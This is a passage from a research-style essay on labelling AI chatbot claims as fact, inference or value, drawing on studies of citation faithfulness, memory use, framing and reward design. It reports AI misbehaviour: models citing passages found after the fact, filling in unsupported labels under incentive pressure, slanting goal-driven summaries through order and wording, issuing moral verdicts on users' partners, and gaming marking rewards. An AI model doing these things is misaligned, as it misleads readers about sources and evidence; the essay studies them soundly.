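The third claim shows the danger of inherited citations. It is a prediction that follows naturally from the first claim, but source 1 may not mention land at all. Han and colleagues therefore treat an inherited citation only as a candidate and test whether the source supports the claim. If a model's fact marks carried over from sentence to sentence, they would need the same test.

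The decision order does not cover the fourth claim. Evidence could settle the claim, but the model neither read it in a source nor inferred it. The model should leave such a claim out. If the claim has to appear, "not classified" is the only honest choice, because an inference mark would imply that there is reasoning to inspect.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A judge model decides whether an uncited sentence makes a concrete factual claim. If it does, the sentence scores zero for recall. Introductions, transitions and summaries of cited claims don't count against the report. The rule treats a comparison or a calculated number as a claim that needs a citation, so training a model with it would push the model to cite its inferences too.

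### Claims from training

Most chatbot answers don't come with documents. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 613 people's donated conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Their counts imply that the chatbots searched the web in about 6% of exchanges, although the share has been rising. In some of the other exchanges, the user would have supplied documents or asked for something that needs no sources, such as rewriting an email.

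Whether a claim is based on a retrieved document also depends on the product. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 ran a search for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

A model that searches can still make claims from its training. In answers that used a search, 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Others had support from another citation or from a search result that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the system found, and these were the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 on a five-point scale for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right after them. Some of the unsupported claims were presumably recalled from training, but others could have been inferred or invented, and it's impossible to tell which from the conversation logs.

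The meaning of "direct support" is unclear for a claim from training. A model has seen the capital of France stated thousands of times, and repeating it is about as close to reporting as a model can get without a document. It may have seen an obscure street mentioned only once, or seen only facts about similar streets, from which it produces something plausible. Abbas and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that a model's memory is good enough for well-known subjects but fails for rare ones. The old speed limit on Mill Road is a rare subject, and the model could state it in the same words, with the same fact mark, whether it remembered the limit or made it up.

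### When memory fills a gap in a text

A model can also draw on memory when it is supposed to rely only on a document. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 public figures. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared those names and asked three commercial models for each person's occupation, age group and country. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and let them answer "cannot determine". For comparison, they also used the same texts with invented names.

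When the text contradicted what a model had learned about the famous person, all three models followed the text. When the text gave no answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always replied that they couldn't determine the occupation, age group or country. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, the age group 14.9% and the country 6.8%, but it never did this with the invented names.

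One text described Sheryl Crow only as someone who likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Luna classed her occupation as entertainment, with the explanation that she "is identified as an entertainer", but the text doesn't identify her as one. The answer depends on an unstated inference that this Sheryl Crow is the singer.

Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person. Someone who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would have scored them 98.6% correct and missed that all 359 were unsupported. Checking fact marks this way would miss the same problem. Suppose the police report doesn't give the cause of the crashes, and the model writes that speeding caused most of them. If that is true, a fact-checker will approve it, but the council will still wrongly believe that the police said so.

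Luna did worse under pressure to be accurate, filling in the occupation 25.7% of the time when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project. With a bonus for every specific answer, it did so 29.3% of the time. Luna's guesses were nearly always right, so guessing was a sensible response to both incentives.

A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous, and was not that person, cut all three rates to zero. It also made Luna more hesitant where the text did give an answer. For example, when the pronouns made the gender clear, its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Hiding the names worked without this drawback, but a chatbot can hardly do that when the question is about the named thing itself, such as Mill Road.

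### Citations found afterwards

A source can support a claim even if the model took the claim from somewhere else, and Ozturk and Aydiner's format allows for this. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation to such a source correct but not *faithful*. Researchers call this kind of citation post-rationalisation.

Abbas and colleagues tested how often models answer from memory instead of from the retrieved passages. If an answer and the passages both contained the year 1982, for example, they replaced 1982 with a false year throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that switched to the false year had used the passages, and one that repeated 1982 had relied on memory.

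The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, made 1.2% of its tested claims from memory, compared with 13.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The highest rate was 15.7%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims.

The rates depend on how far off the false year was. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Some of these models may have used the passage but rejected a date that looked absurd. The results also don't justify predicting higher rates for still larger models, since the three commercial models in Wang and Song's experiment never answered from memory when the text contradicted it. Wang and Song had instructed them to use only the text,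 which surely helped.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support test on these claims, and it did no better than chance at identifying the ones that came from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passages no longer contained the year the model gave. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the result also shows that the automatic test was poor at comparing dates.

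The best of the other methods compared how likely the model was to write the year with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it correctly identified which was which about 79% of the time. That was too weak to use, because most of the claims it flagged would have been false alarms. It mainly detected whether the model could give the year without the passages. One model could have made 220 of the tested claims without the passages, but when the passages were altered, it followed them for 191 of those claims.

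In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

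Citations moved in this way for 9–15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model did no better. Their training had rewarded correct answers, which evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

This test shows that a few matching words can decide which passage gets the citation, but not that the original answer came from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found something similar inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the parts that drive citation relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same people or things. Nobody has run either study on the largest commercial models.

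It is fair to ask why the order matters if the passage supports the claim. A councillor who wants to confirm the 14 crashes only needs a page that says 14. The trouble comes when the model looks for agreement. Suppose its memory of the old speed limit has a 70% chance of being right. Pages on the subject agree with a correct memory 90% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time. If the system picks one page at random and it agrees, the chance that the memory is right rises to

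$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 95\%$$

But if the system looks through 20 independent pages and cites any one that agrees, it will almost certainly find one when the memory is right, and it will also find one $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of the time when the memory is wrong. The chance that the memory is right is then only

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.88} \approx 73\%$$

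The reader sees the same citation whether the system took the claim from the cited page or made the claim first and found the page afterwards. A citation found afterwards is good evidence only if the system would also have reported pages that disagreed.

### Whether models can report their own sources

A model may be able to tell where its claim came from even if outsiders can't. The best evidence for this comes from Afendulev and colleagues, who showed that a model's report of its source depends on a trace left over from producing the answer. In their two smaller models, they also measured the average difference between the traces left by helpful and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted that difference. When the change was large enough, it reversed 98.9–100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

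Making the same adjustment while a model was still answering sometimes changed whether it answered from the document or from memory. The trace therefore seems to be related to which source the model uses, not only to what the model later says about that source. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cautions that although researchers can read this choice from a model's internal state and steer it, this doesn't prove that the model relies on the same signal when nobody interferes.

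Afendulev and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the reports are, but the share of runs with both the expected answer and the expected report is a hint, and in most conditions it was 92–100%. When the document says that the capital of France is Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", the answer must have come from the document. When the document is about snow and the model answers "Paris", it must have come from memory. In such simple cases the models usually reported the right source. But when the document also says Paris, nobody knows which report would be right, and this kind of agreement between document and memory is the most common case in real use.

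Models sometimes report a conflict between a passage and what they recall from training without being asked. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' tests of the 14-billion-parameter model, it gave the false year from the passage, added the year it recalled and flagged that the passage seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. A fact mark needs this behaviour because it shows the reader both the document's claim and that the model recalls something different.

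Feedback may not make such reports easier to trust. Ranjan and colleagues found that correcting the models' mistakes made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The researchers' word-pair tests also suggest that a model should mark each claim as it writes it.

### What a fact mark can promise

When a model uses a retrieved document, a fact mark can indicate that a particular passage states the claim. To support the mark, the system has to store the passage, link to it and test whether it supports the claim. Readers who doubt the mark can repeat the test, though it's unclear how many will. The mark doesn't show that the passage is true or that the model got the claim from it. The error rates in AI-Q suggest that the mark will be most reliable when the model works from an extract of one document instead of notes on several.

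Without a document, the mark can promise much less. It can only say that the model is repeating something from training and isn't aware of having reasoned its way there. Readers can't check this, and it relies on the kind of self-report that researchers have tested only on simple questions. A developer could reserve the fact mark for claims with documents, but then most chatbot answers would have no fact marks, even on the capital of France. It seems better to keep the mark and say where the claim came from:

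| What happened | What the model could write |
|---|---|
| The police report gives the number | Police recorded 14 injury crashes *(fact, police report)* |
| The model remembered the old limit and didn't search | The limit used to be 40 km/h *(fact, from memory)* |
| The model remembered it, then searched | The limit used to be 40 km/h *(fact, from memory; one newspaper column agrees, two pages say 50)* |
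| The police report doesn't mention causes | The police report doesn't say what caused the crashes *(fact, police report)* |

The second row is the weakest, because a false memory would look the same as a true one. For an obscure detail like this, the model should search before it answers, or leave it out.

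## Marking value judgments

The argument for treating value judgments separately goes back at least to 1740, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moralists would write for pages about what is the case and then switch, without comment, to what people ought to do. Hume thought that "ought" adds something new, so a writer who uses it should explain where it came from.

The Mill Road answer makes the same jump. A councillor can accept that police recorded 14 injury crashes and that a 30 km/h limit would prevent about one a year, and still think the benefit isn't worth slowing everyone down. "The council should lower the limit" only follows with another premise, for example that preventing one injury crash a year is worth adding a minute to each journey. The model can include that premise in the sentence: "If the council thinks one fewer injury crash a year is worth a minute's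 delay, it should lower the limit." The new sentence is an inference, and the council decides whether the condition holds.

Hume also made a much stronger claim. He argued that however closely observers examine a murder, they find only actions, motives and feelings, and no separate fact of its wrongness, because the disapproval is in the observer. In the twentieth century the *logical positivists*, who wanted all knowledge to be testable in the way science is, went further. Rudolf Carnap, one of their leaders, dismissed statements about right and wrong as nonsense. The value mark relies only on the point about the missing premise, so a developer can use it without deciding whether moral claims can be true.

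### Words that describe and judge at once

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Hilary Putnam (2002) argued against the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative. His main example is the word "cruel". Calling a child's teacher very cruel implies that the teacher isn't a good person, but a historian can use the word purely as description when writing that a king's cruelty provoked several rebellions. Philosophers call such words *thick ethical concepts*, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong".

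Putnam argues that "cruel" can't be split into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval, because nobody can state the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons caused terrible pain before they had anaesthetics, but they weren't normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person so that the talent comes to nothing may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To apply the word to a new case, people have to see the case, at least in imagination, from the point of view of those who care about cruelty.

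Another reply is that some of these words, such as "rude", are simply factual. The philosopher R. M. Hare described a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting at him and then cheerfully admitted that it was rude. Hare concluded that the boy could accept the description without disapproving of what he had done. Putnam answers that the boy may think rudeness is bad but that his classmate deserved it. That seems to me the right account of the word, but a labeller would still have to guess what a particular speaker meant.

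Putnam calls the distinction between fact and value "useful in some contexts", much like the distinction between chemical statements and other statements. He rejects the assumptions that every statement must fall on one side and that people can't reason about values. A rulebook can accommodate both points. It can let labellers mark "The regime was cruel" as a value judgment and also as a fact or inference, without splitting the sentence.

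Putnam also points out that scientists use values such as simplicity and coherence to choose between theories. A model does something similar when it relies on one source over another. The fact mark still has meaning because, as the philosopher Ángel Manuel Faerna argues in discussing Putnam, people can make objective judgments about facts that are entangled with values.

### Splitting "The road is dangerous"

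"Dangerous" is easier to split than "cruel", because people can state a risk without using the word. Suppose Mill Road is 2 km long and carries 4,000 vehicles a day. Over five years that is 14.6 million vehicle-kilometres, so 14 injury crashes come to about 0.96 per million. If similar roads average 0.5, the model could write:

> Mill Road has about one recorded injury crash per million vehicle-kilometres, roughly twice the average for similar roads *(inference)*. The council should not accept a risk that high *(value)*.

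A councillor who disagrees can now say which part they dispute. They might argue that the traffic count is out of date, or that twice the average is tolerable on a road with so few alternatives.

The standard can come from someone other than the model. If the council has already decided to treat any road above 0.8 as high-risk, then "Mill Road is high-risk under the council's policy" is an inference, because the model is only applying a value judgment the council made when it adopted the policy.

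The risk estimate still depends partly on values. If traffic doubles and the number of injuries stays the same, the injury rate per vehicle-kilometre halves. A driver might reasonably call that a safer road, but a parent whose child walks to school may care more about how many people get hurt each year, which hasn't changed. Counting a crash that causes a bruise the same as one that causes a death is also a value judgment. The model should name the measure it used and, where another sensible measure would support the opposite conclusion, give that one too.

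### Values in an answer without value judgments

Choosing a measure is one of several ways a model can bring values into an answer without writing an evaluative sentence. A model writing about Mill Road also decides whether to mention noise and delivery times, whether to compare the lower limit with doing nothing or with building a crossing, and whether delays to ambulances count as a risk. Even the options it lists can favor one side. A labeller checking each claim in the answer could still find only facts and inferences.

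In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how far a model can tilt a message this way. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must make a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario included six facts, three in favor and three against, which the models had to treat as true. In one condition, they asked the models for a summary to support the decision. In the other, they gave the models a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist for a program that aims to sign up more families. The facts and their order were the same in both.

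The models hardly ever left facts out. With a goal, they still included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without. What changed was the presentation:

- All 12 models tended to move favorable facts ahead of unfavorable ones, 11 of them significantly. Averaged across models, the chance that the favorable fact in a pair came first rose by about 11 percentage points, with ties counted as half.
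- All 12 worded the facts in a way that suited the goal better. The average shift was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Seven gave significantly more space to the favorable facts.

In the insurance example, the summary described a yearly maximum of $8,900 in costs as "just $8,900" and a refusal to cover most care outside the network as an "emergency safety net". The summary kept the facts, so a program that compared them with the source would probably have approved them. A strict labeller could mark "just" as a value judgment, but no mark on a claim would show that the good news came first. The summary also said that the restriction kept premiums low, and a correct marking system should catch that claim because none of the six facts supported it.

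Two people compared 50 pairs of answers, without knowing which answers were goal-driven, to test whether readers would find such summaries misleading. They picked the goal-driven answer as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the smallest. An answer can therefore mislead even when its facts are right, but these pairs come from the two extremes, so they don't show how misleading a typical answer is.

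Giannouris and colleagues may understate the problem of omission, because a model with six facts and room for all of them has little reason to drop any. When answering the council, a model could choose among hundreds of facts about speed limits, and a reader would have no list to compare the answer with.

Adding an instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying it cut the shift in wording by almost two-thirds in the two small models tested. For Mill Road, it would also help if the model disclosed its choices: "I compared injuries and journey times. I did not consider noise or the cost of new signs." A councillor who cares about noise would then know to ask about it.

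### Moral verdicts in real conversations

The council's question is public, and other people will argue about the answer. Many people ask chatbots for value judgments in private. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse placed to run their own life, and illustrated them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

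- *Reality distortion* means coming to hold false beliefs, for instance that the forest is only scrubland.
- *Value judgment distortion* means making judgments that don't fit one's own values. The person knows what the forest is and cares about it, but the conversation pushes them into ranking economic needs first.
- *Action distortion* means acting against one's values, for instance by submitting a comment that an AI drafted and that doesn't express one's view.

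The researchers usually couldn't observe what people really valued, so they measured the *potential* for each distortion. For value judgments, this meant how far a user handed moral questions over to the AI. At the moderate level, the AI becomes a judge of right and wrong. At the severe level, the user hands over moral judgment systematically, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

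| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Another Claude model assigned the levels. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

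In the severe cases of value judgment distortion, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. These words are thick concepts in Putnam's sense, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Sharma and colleagues list "he is clearly a narcissist" as reality distortion because it is a diagnosis, but they also list "narcissistic" among the moral verdicts, and they acknowledge that a judgment of character can belong to either category. A model that marks its claims should mark such a statement as both an inference and a value judgment, and in most of these conversations it should also say that it has heard only one side.

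A value mark alone might not help these users much. They asked questions such as "am I wrong?", so they presumably knew they were getting a moral opinion, and they rarely pushed back. The model would help more by stating the standard it is applying, such as "If you think partners should never read each other's messages, then this was a serious breach." The user can then notice if they disagree with it. But users may not welcome this. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which is a reason for developers to be careful when training models on such ratings.

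The study found no case in the main sample where a value judgment had demonstrably been distorted. This isn't very reassuring, because the researchers could detect distortion only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Their definitions also assume that each person must discover their values for themselves, a view not everyone shares. For example, if a man hits his wife and an AI tells her that this is abuse, most people would say it has helped her see something true.

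### Testing whether a recommendation holds up

Nobody can check a recommendation against a right answer in the way they can check a crash count. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how widely it holds instead. Their method applies to choices between two options. For "Should Mill Road have a limit of 30 or 50 km/h?", it would work roughly like this:

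1. Ask the same question ten more times.
2. Ask it in other ways that shouldn't matter, for example by swapping the options or asking which limit would be worse.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as Mill Road near the school or late at night.
4. Ask about broader or related cases, such as all roads in the town.

If the model changes its choice in either of the first two steps, the recommendation has "no warrant". If the choice first changes in the third step, the warrant is "conditional", and if it first changes in the fourth, the warrant is "basic". If the choice doesn't change in any of the four steps, the warrant is "strong". A change in the third step can be the most useful result for the council, because it might show that the case for 30 km/h depends on the school.

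Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on 100 everyday questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one of the first two steps on 25 questions and passed every step on 36. The small Llama 3.1 8B failed one of the first two steps on 81. People answering the same questions agreed with one another more often when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, a link that was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

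The models' stated confidence did not match their results. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both failed the first two steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but it never changed its choice.

The test is strict because a single changed answer fails a step. The first two steps involve about 14 questions, so a model with an otherwise stable preference that slipped at random on 2% of them would fail about a quarter of the time ($1 - 0.98^{14}$).

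A stable recommendation can also be wrong. As Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge, a model that never changes its answers could earn "strong warrant" for everything. A model that always puts drivers' time ahead of pedestrians' safety, for example, will consistently recommend 50 km/h. Developers could expose this by varying the values as well as the circumstances in the third step, with prompts such as "Suppose the council cares mainly about journey times" and "Suppose it cares mainly about children walking to school". If the recommendation changes, it should be marked as depending on the council's priorities.

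### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidelines on when their models should give opinions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to answer from an objective point of view by default and let them decline to give personal opinions on sensitive topics. Models were to describe the main views on contested questions fairly, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

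Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing politics. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, and if asked, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

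The constitution therefore relies on much the same distinction as the marks, but both documents deal more with whether to give an opinion than with how to label it. OpenAI's tests take a similar approach. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with another model scoring the answers for five kinds of bias. One, *personal political expression*, is presenting a political opinion as the model's own instead of attributing it to someone. Another is covering one side more fully than the other, which is closer to what Giannouris and colleagues measured.

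Marking an opinion as a value judgment wouldn't stop an answer from failing the test for personal political expression, because the opinion would still be the model's own. "Residents' groups say the council should lower the limit" would probably pass, and a recommendation that depends on the council's priorities might too. A developer who uses both the marks and a test like this will have to decide whether a marked opinion counts as a fault.

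### Open advocacy and settled moral claims

That decision is difficult because a model could end up being allowed to say anything as long as it adds *(value)*. It could then give millions of people the same political advice, and the mark may make it look honest. Opinion labels seem to have had that effect for news outlets in Otis's first experiment.

A model that keeps quiet about its values can still influence people, though. The models in the insurance scenarios could steer a family through word order and tone, whereas the family can at least argue with an open recommendation. A reasonable compromise is to require the model to mark any value judgment it makes, and to keep separate rules on when it may recommend anything. For example, the model could simply choose between two fonts, but tie its recommendation on a contested political question to the user's stated priorities.

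Value marks may also make settled moral claims look like matters of taste. "Slavery was wrong" depends on a standard of right and wrong, so it gets the same mark as "The blue logo looks better". Many people in Pew's survey seemed to use "opinion" for statements they didn't accept, and some readers will take the mark as an invitation to disagree. Putnam complained that people use the phrase "value judgment" as a "discussion-stopper", to avoid examining their convictions.

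The marking rules could seem unfair here. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is marked as fact because experts agree on it, but "Slavery was wrong" is marked as a value judgment no matter how many people agree. The defence is that the mark shows what a claim depends on, and a claim that depends on a moral standard can still be as certain as anything people believe. That is a good answer for philosophers, but for ordinary readers it would be safer to call the mark "value", never "opinion", and to add how widely people share the standard, as the fact mark can add a source: "Slavery was wrong *(value, almost universally shared)*."

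## Training a model to write the marks

Once a developer has written the marking rules, there are four ways to get marks into a model's answers:

| Route | What the developer does | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts the rules in the model's instructions | A few marked answers as examples | The model may produce marks without tracking where its claims came from |
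| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on marked answers | Hundreds or thousands of answers, with the documents behind them | The model may learn which wording goes with which mark |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores the marks the model writes | Questions, and a judge that can check support | The model learns whatever scores well |
| Detector | Has a second program mark the finished answer | Labelled claims, and sometimes access to the model's internal states | The text often doesn't show where a claim came from |

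No published study seems to have compared these routes for the three marks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, compared three of them on a close relative, a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on topics from real chatbot conversations:

| Method | Rank correlation between score and accuracy | Calibration error |
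|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.13 | 22.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.51 | 15.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 2.5% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse scores | 0.60 | 5.0% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that sentences with higher scores were always more accurate, and 0 would mean that scores and accuracy were unrelated. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in correlation, while the other two methods mainly improve calibration. The three marks have no numerical scale to calibrate, so fine-tuning might do relatively better with marks than it did with scores.

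### Instructions in the prompt

The quickest method is to put the rulebook's three questions and a few marked answers in the model's instructions. The developer can change a rule and see the effect within minutes. Researchers have prompted models in much the same way to tag facts in their reasoning.

A second prompt in the same study had a calibration error of only 6.0% but a correlation of 0.09. A model can get this result by giving nearly every sentence the same high score when most sentences are right. The equivalent with marks would be to call nearly everything a fact.

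Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that earlier attempts to make models express their uncertainty honestly helped only modestly, and that the prompting method also made models less accurate at the task itself. But current large models follow long instructions much better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a prompt may be good enough for some uses. Prompting also produces the drafts that fine-tuning needs.

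### Fine-tuning on marked answers

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, built a set of training answers with a confidence score on every claim. Their method adapts well to marks:

1. Collect questions, along with the documents the model would have when answering them. For some questions, make a second version with the key passage missing.
2. Have the model draft marked answers, using the rulebook and a few examples. Save everything the model had in front of it, and throw away drafts in the wrong format.
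3. Have people check each mark against the documents. Two people should mark a sample separately, to see how well they agree.
4. Correct the wrong marks but keep the wording of the claims. Delete any claim that is false or has neither a source nor any reasoning behind it.
5. Count the marks, and add answers if one kind is rare.
6. Fine-tune the model on these answers, mixed with ordinary answers to other kinds of questions.
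7. Spot-check about a hundred marks in new answers by hand, including some pairs with and without the key passage.

The idea of removing passages comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Each of their questions needed two paragraphs to answer, and they removed neither, one or both. For Mill Road, the model would get the council's question once with the police report and once without it. If it writes "Police recorded 14 injury crashes *(fact, police report)*" both times, the mark depends on the wording. These pairs are probably the most valuable examples in the set, because the same sentence deserves a fact mark only when the model has the report.

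The mix of marks matters because a model can keep overusing a common one. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a small model to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, one version said it about 60% of the time and the other about 30%. The 60% version did worse after reinforcement learning, and Jha and colleagues think it never recovered from the fine-tuning.

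Mixing ordinary answers into the training data should protect the model's other skills. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one of their maths models on just 500 examples before reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped significantly. They suspect the model forgot some of what it had known.

Having people check every mark is slow, so a developer may want a stronger model to supply the marks instead. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) includes instructions for such a labeller, which sorts finished sentences into reported facts and views, the writer's own stance, and filler. It has no category for inferences. Adding one would leave the main problem, which is that a labeller shown only the sentence about 2.8 crashes a year can't tell whether the model read that average or worked it out. A model trained on such marks learns to mark claims by how they sound rather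 than by where they came from.

Showing the labeller the documents helps only with claims that come from them. A large labeller may still recall the old speed limit on Mill Road from memory and mark it as a fact. The smaller model being trained may not have learned that limit, and in that case it learns to put fact marks on details it has to make up. A safer method is to ask the smaller model the same question several times without documents, and to use the fact mark only if its answers agree and a reliable source confirms them.

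The evidence a labeller has may matter more than its ability. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o check each sentence of the training answers against web pages. When they used a copy of the small model instead, the results were only slightly worse.

### What a model learns from labelled text

Fine-tuning on marked answers could also teach the model the claims in those answers without their marks. Suppose a training answer includes "Traffic on Mill Road has probably doubled *(inference)*". The developer wants the model to learn how to use the mark, but the model may also learn that traffic has doubled, and not that this was an inference.

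Something similar happens with documents labelled as fiction. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on false stories, including one in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had strongly worded notices before and after it stating that it was untrue. The resulting models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Mayne and colleagues, who had established the effect earlier in 2026, call it *Negation Neglect*.

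The table shows how often models treated the claims as false after different kinds of training:

| Training | Sheeran | An invented dentist | Invented novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without notices, using Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices made no consistent difference. Models understand them when they read the document during a conversation, so the problem lies in training. Penman suggests the notice may be too small a part of the text to have much effect on what the model learns.

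*Goggles* is a set of small networks that change the training process instead of the text. Fine-tuning calculates a *gradient* for each document, which is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to make the document more probable. Goggles alters this gradient. Penman trained the networks so that a model fine-tuned on a false document would answer questions like a copy of the model that had been told the document was fiction. Penman reports that models trained with Goggles identified claims as fictional about 91% of the time overall, which is slightly above the average of the four results in the table.

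The method isn't ready for general use. Training one Goggles module takes about 190 GPU-hours, and each module works for only one kind of label and one model setup. Penman tested it only on small add-on adapters for a single model, not on full training. A module also fails if later fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate than the module was trained with.

A simpler method fine-tunes the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy that treats the documents as fiction. It did about as well on the two subjects where Penman tried it, with 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. However, every subject needs its own questions and answers.

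Developers who train on marked text should keep false claims out of the training answers, even correctly marked ones, because a mark won't reliably stop a model from believing a false claim. During fine-tuning, they should put documents in the prompt so that the model practises reporting from a document instead of memorising it. If a model must learn an uncertain claim, the training set should include questions about it whose answers use the mark, because a marked document alone may not be enough.

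Penman's notices surrounded whole documents, but a mark beside each claim might work better. The models in *It's All Training* trained on text with confidence symbols next to individual claims, and the symbols the larger models wrote were a useful guide to their answers. This doesn't show whether they doubt the claims marked "uncertain" in their training text, because a model could learn to write marks sensibly and still believe everything it read.

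### A reward for correct marks

For reinforcement learning, the developer needs a score that makes honest marking pay. Suppose a fact mark earns 1 if the claim has direct support and loses $c$ if it doesn't, while an inference mark always earns $a$. If the chance of support is $p$, the expected reward for a fact mark is

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)p - c$$

This is more than $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}$$

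With $c = 2$, the model should use the fact mark when the chance of support is above 0.77 if $a = 0.3$, or above 0.97 if $a = 0.9$. The same formula applies to a model that chooses between answering a question and saying "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) calculates that a model that receives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. The formula gives the same threshold for $c = 1$ and $a = 0$.

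A generous $a$ does more than raise the threshold. Take an answer with ten claims whose chances of support are 99%, 98%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 5%, and keep $c$ at 2:

| | $a = 0.3$ | $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact marks under the best marking | 7 | 2 |
| Expected reward for the best marking | 6.07 | 9.11 |
| Expected reward for marking everything as inference | 3.00 | 9.00 |

Careful marking earns twice as much reward as marking every claim as an inference when $a$ is 0.3, but only about 1% more when $a$ is 0.9. Because training relies on noisy samples, the model may never learn from a difference that small, and readers would then see every claim marked as an inference.

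Jha and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with "I don't know" in place of the inference mark. They trained two small models on medical questions with four possible answers. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the formula gives the threshold for each value of $a$:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
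| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
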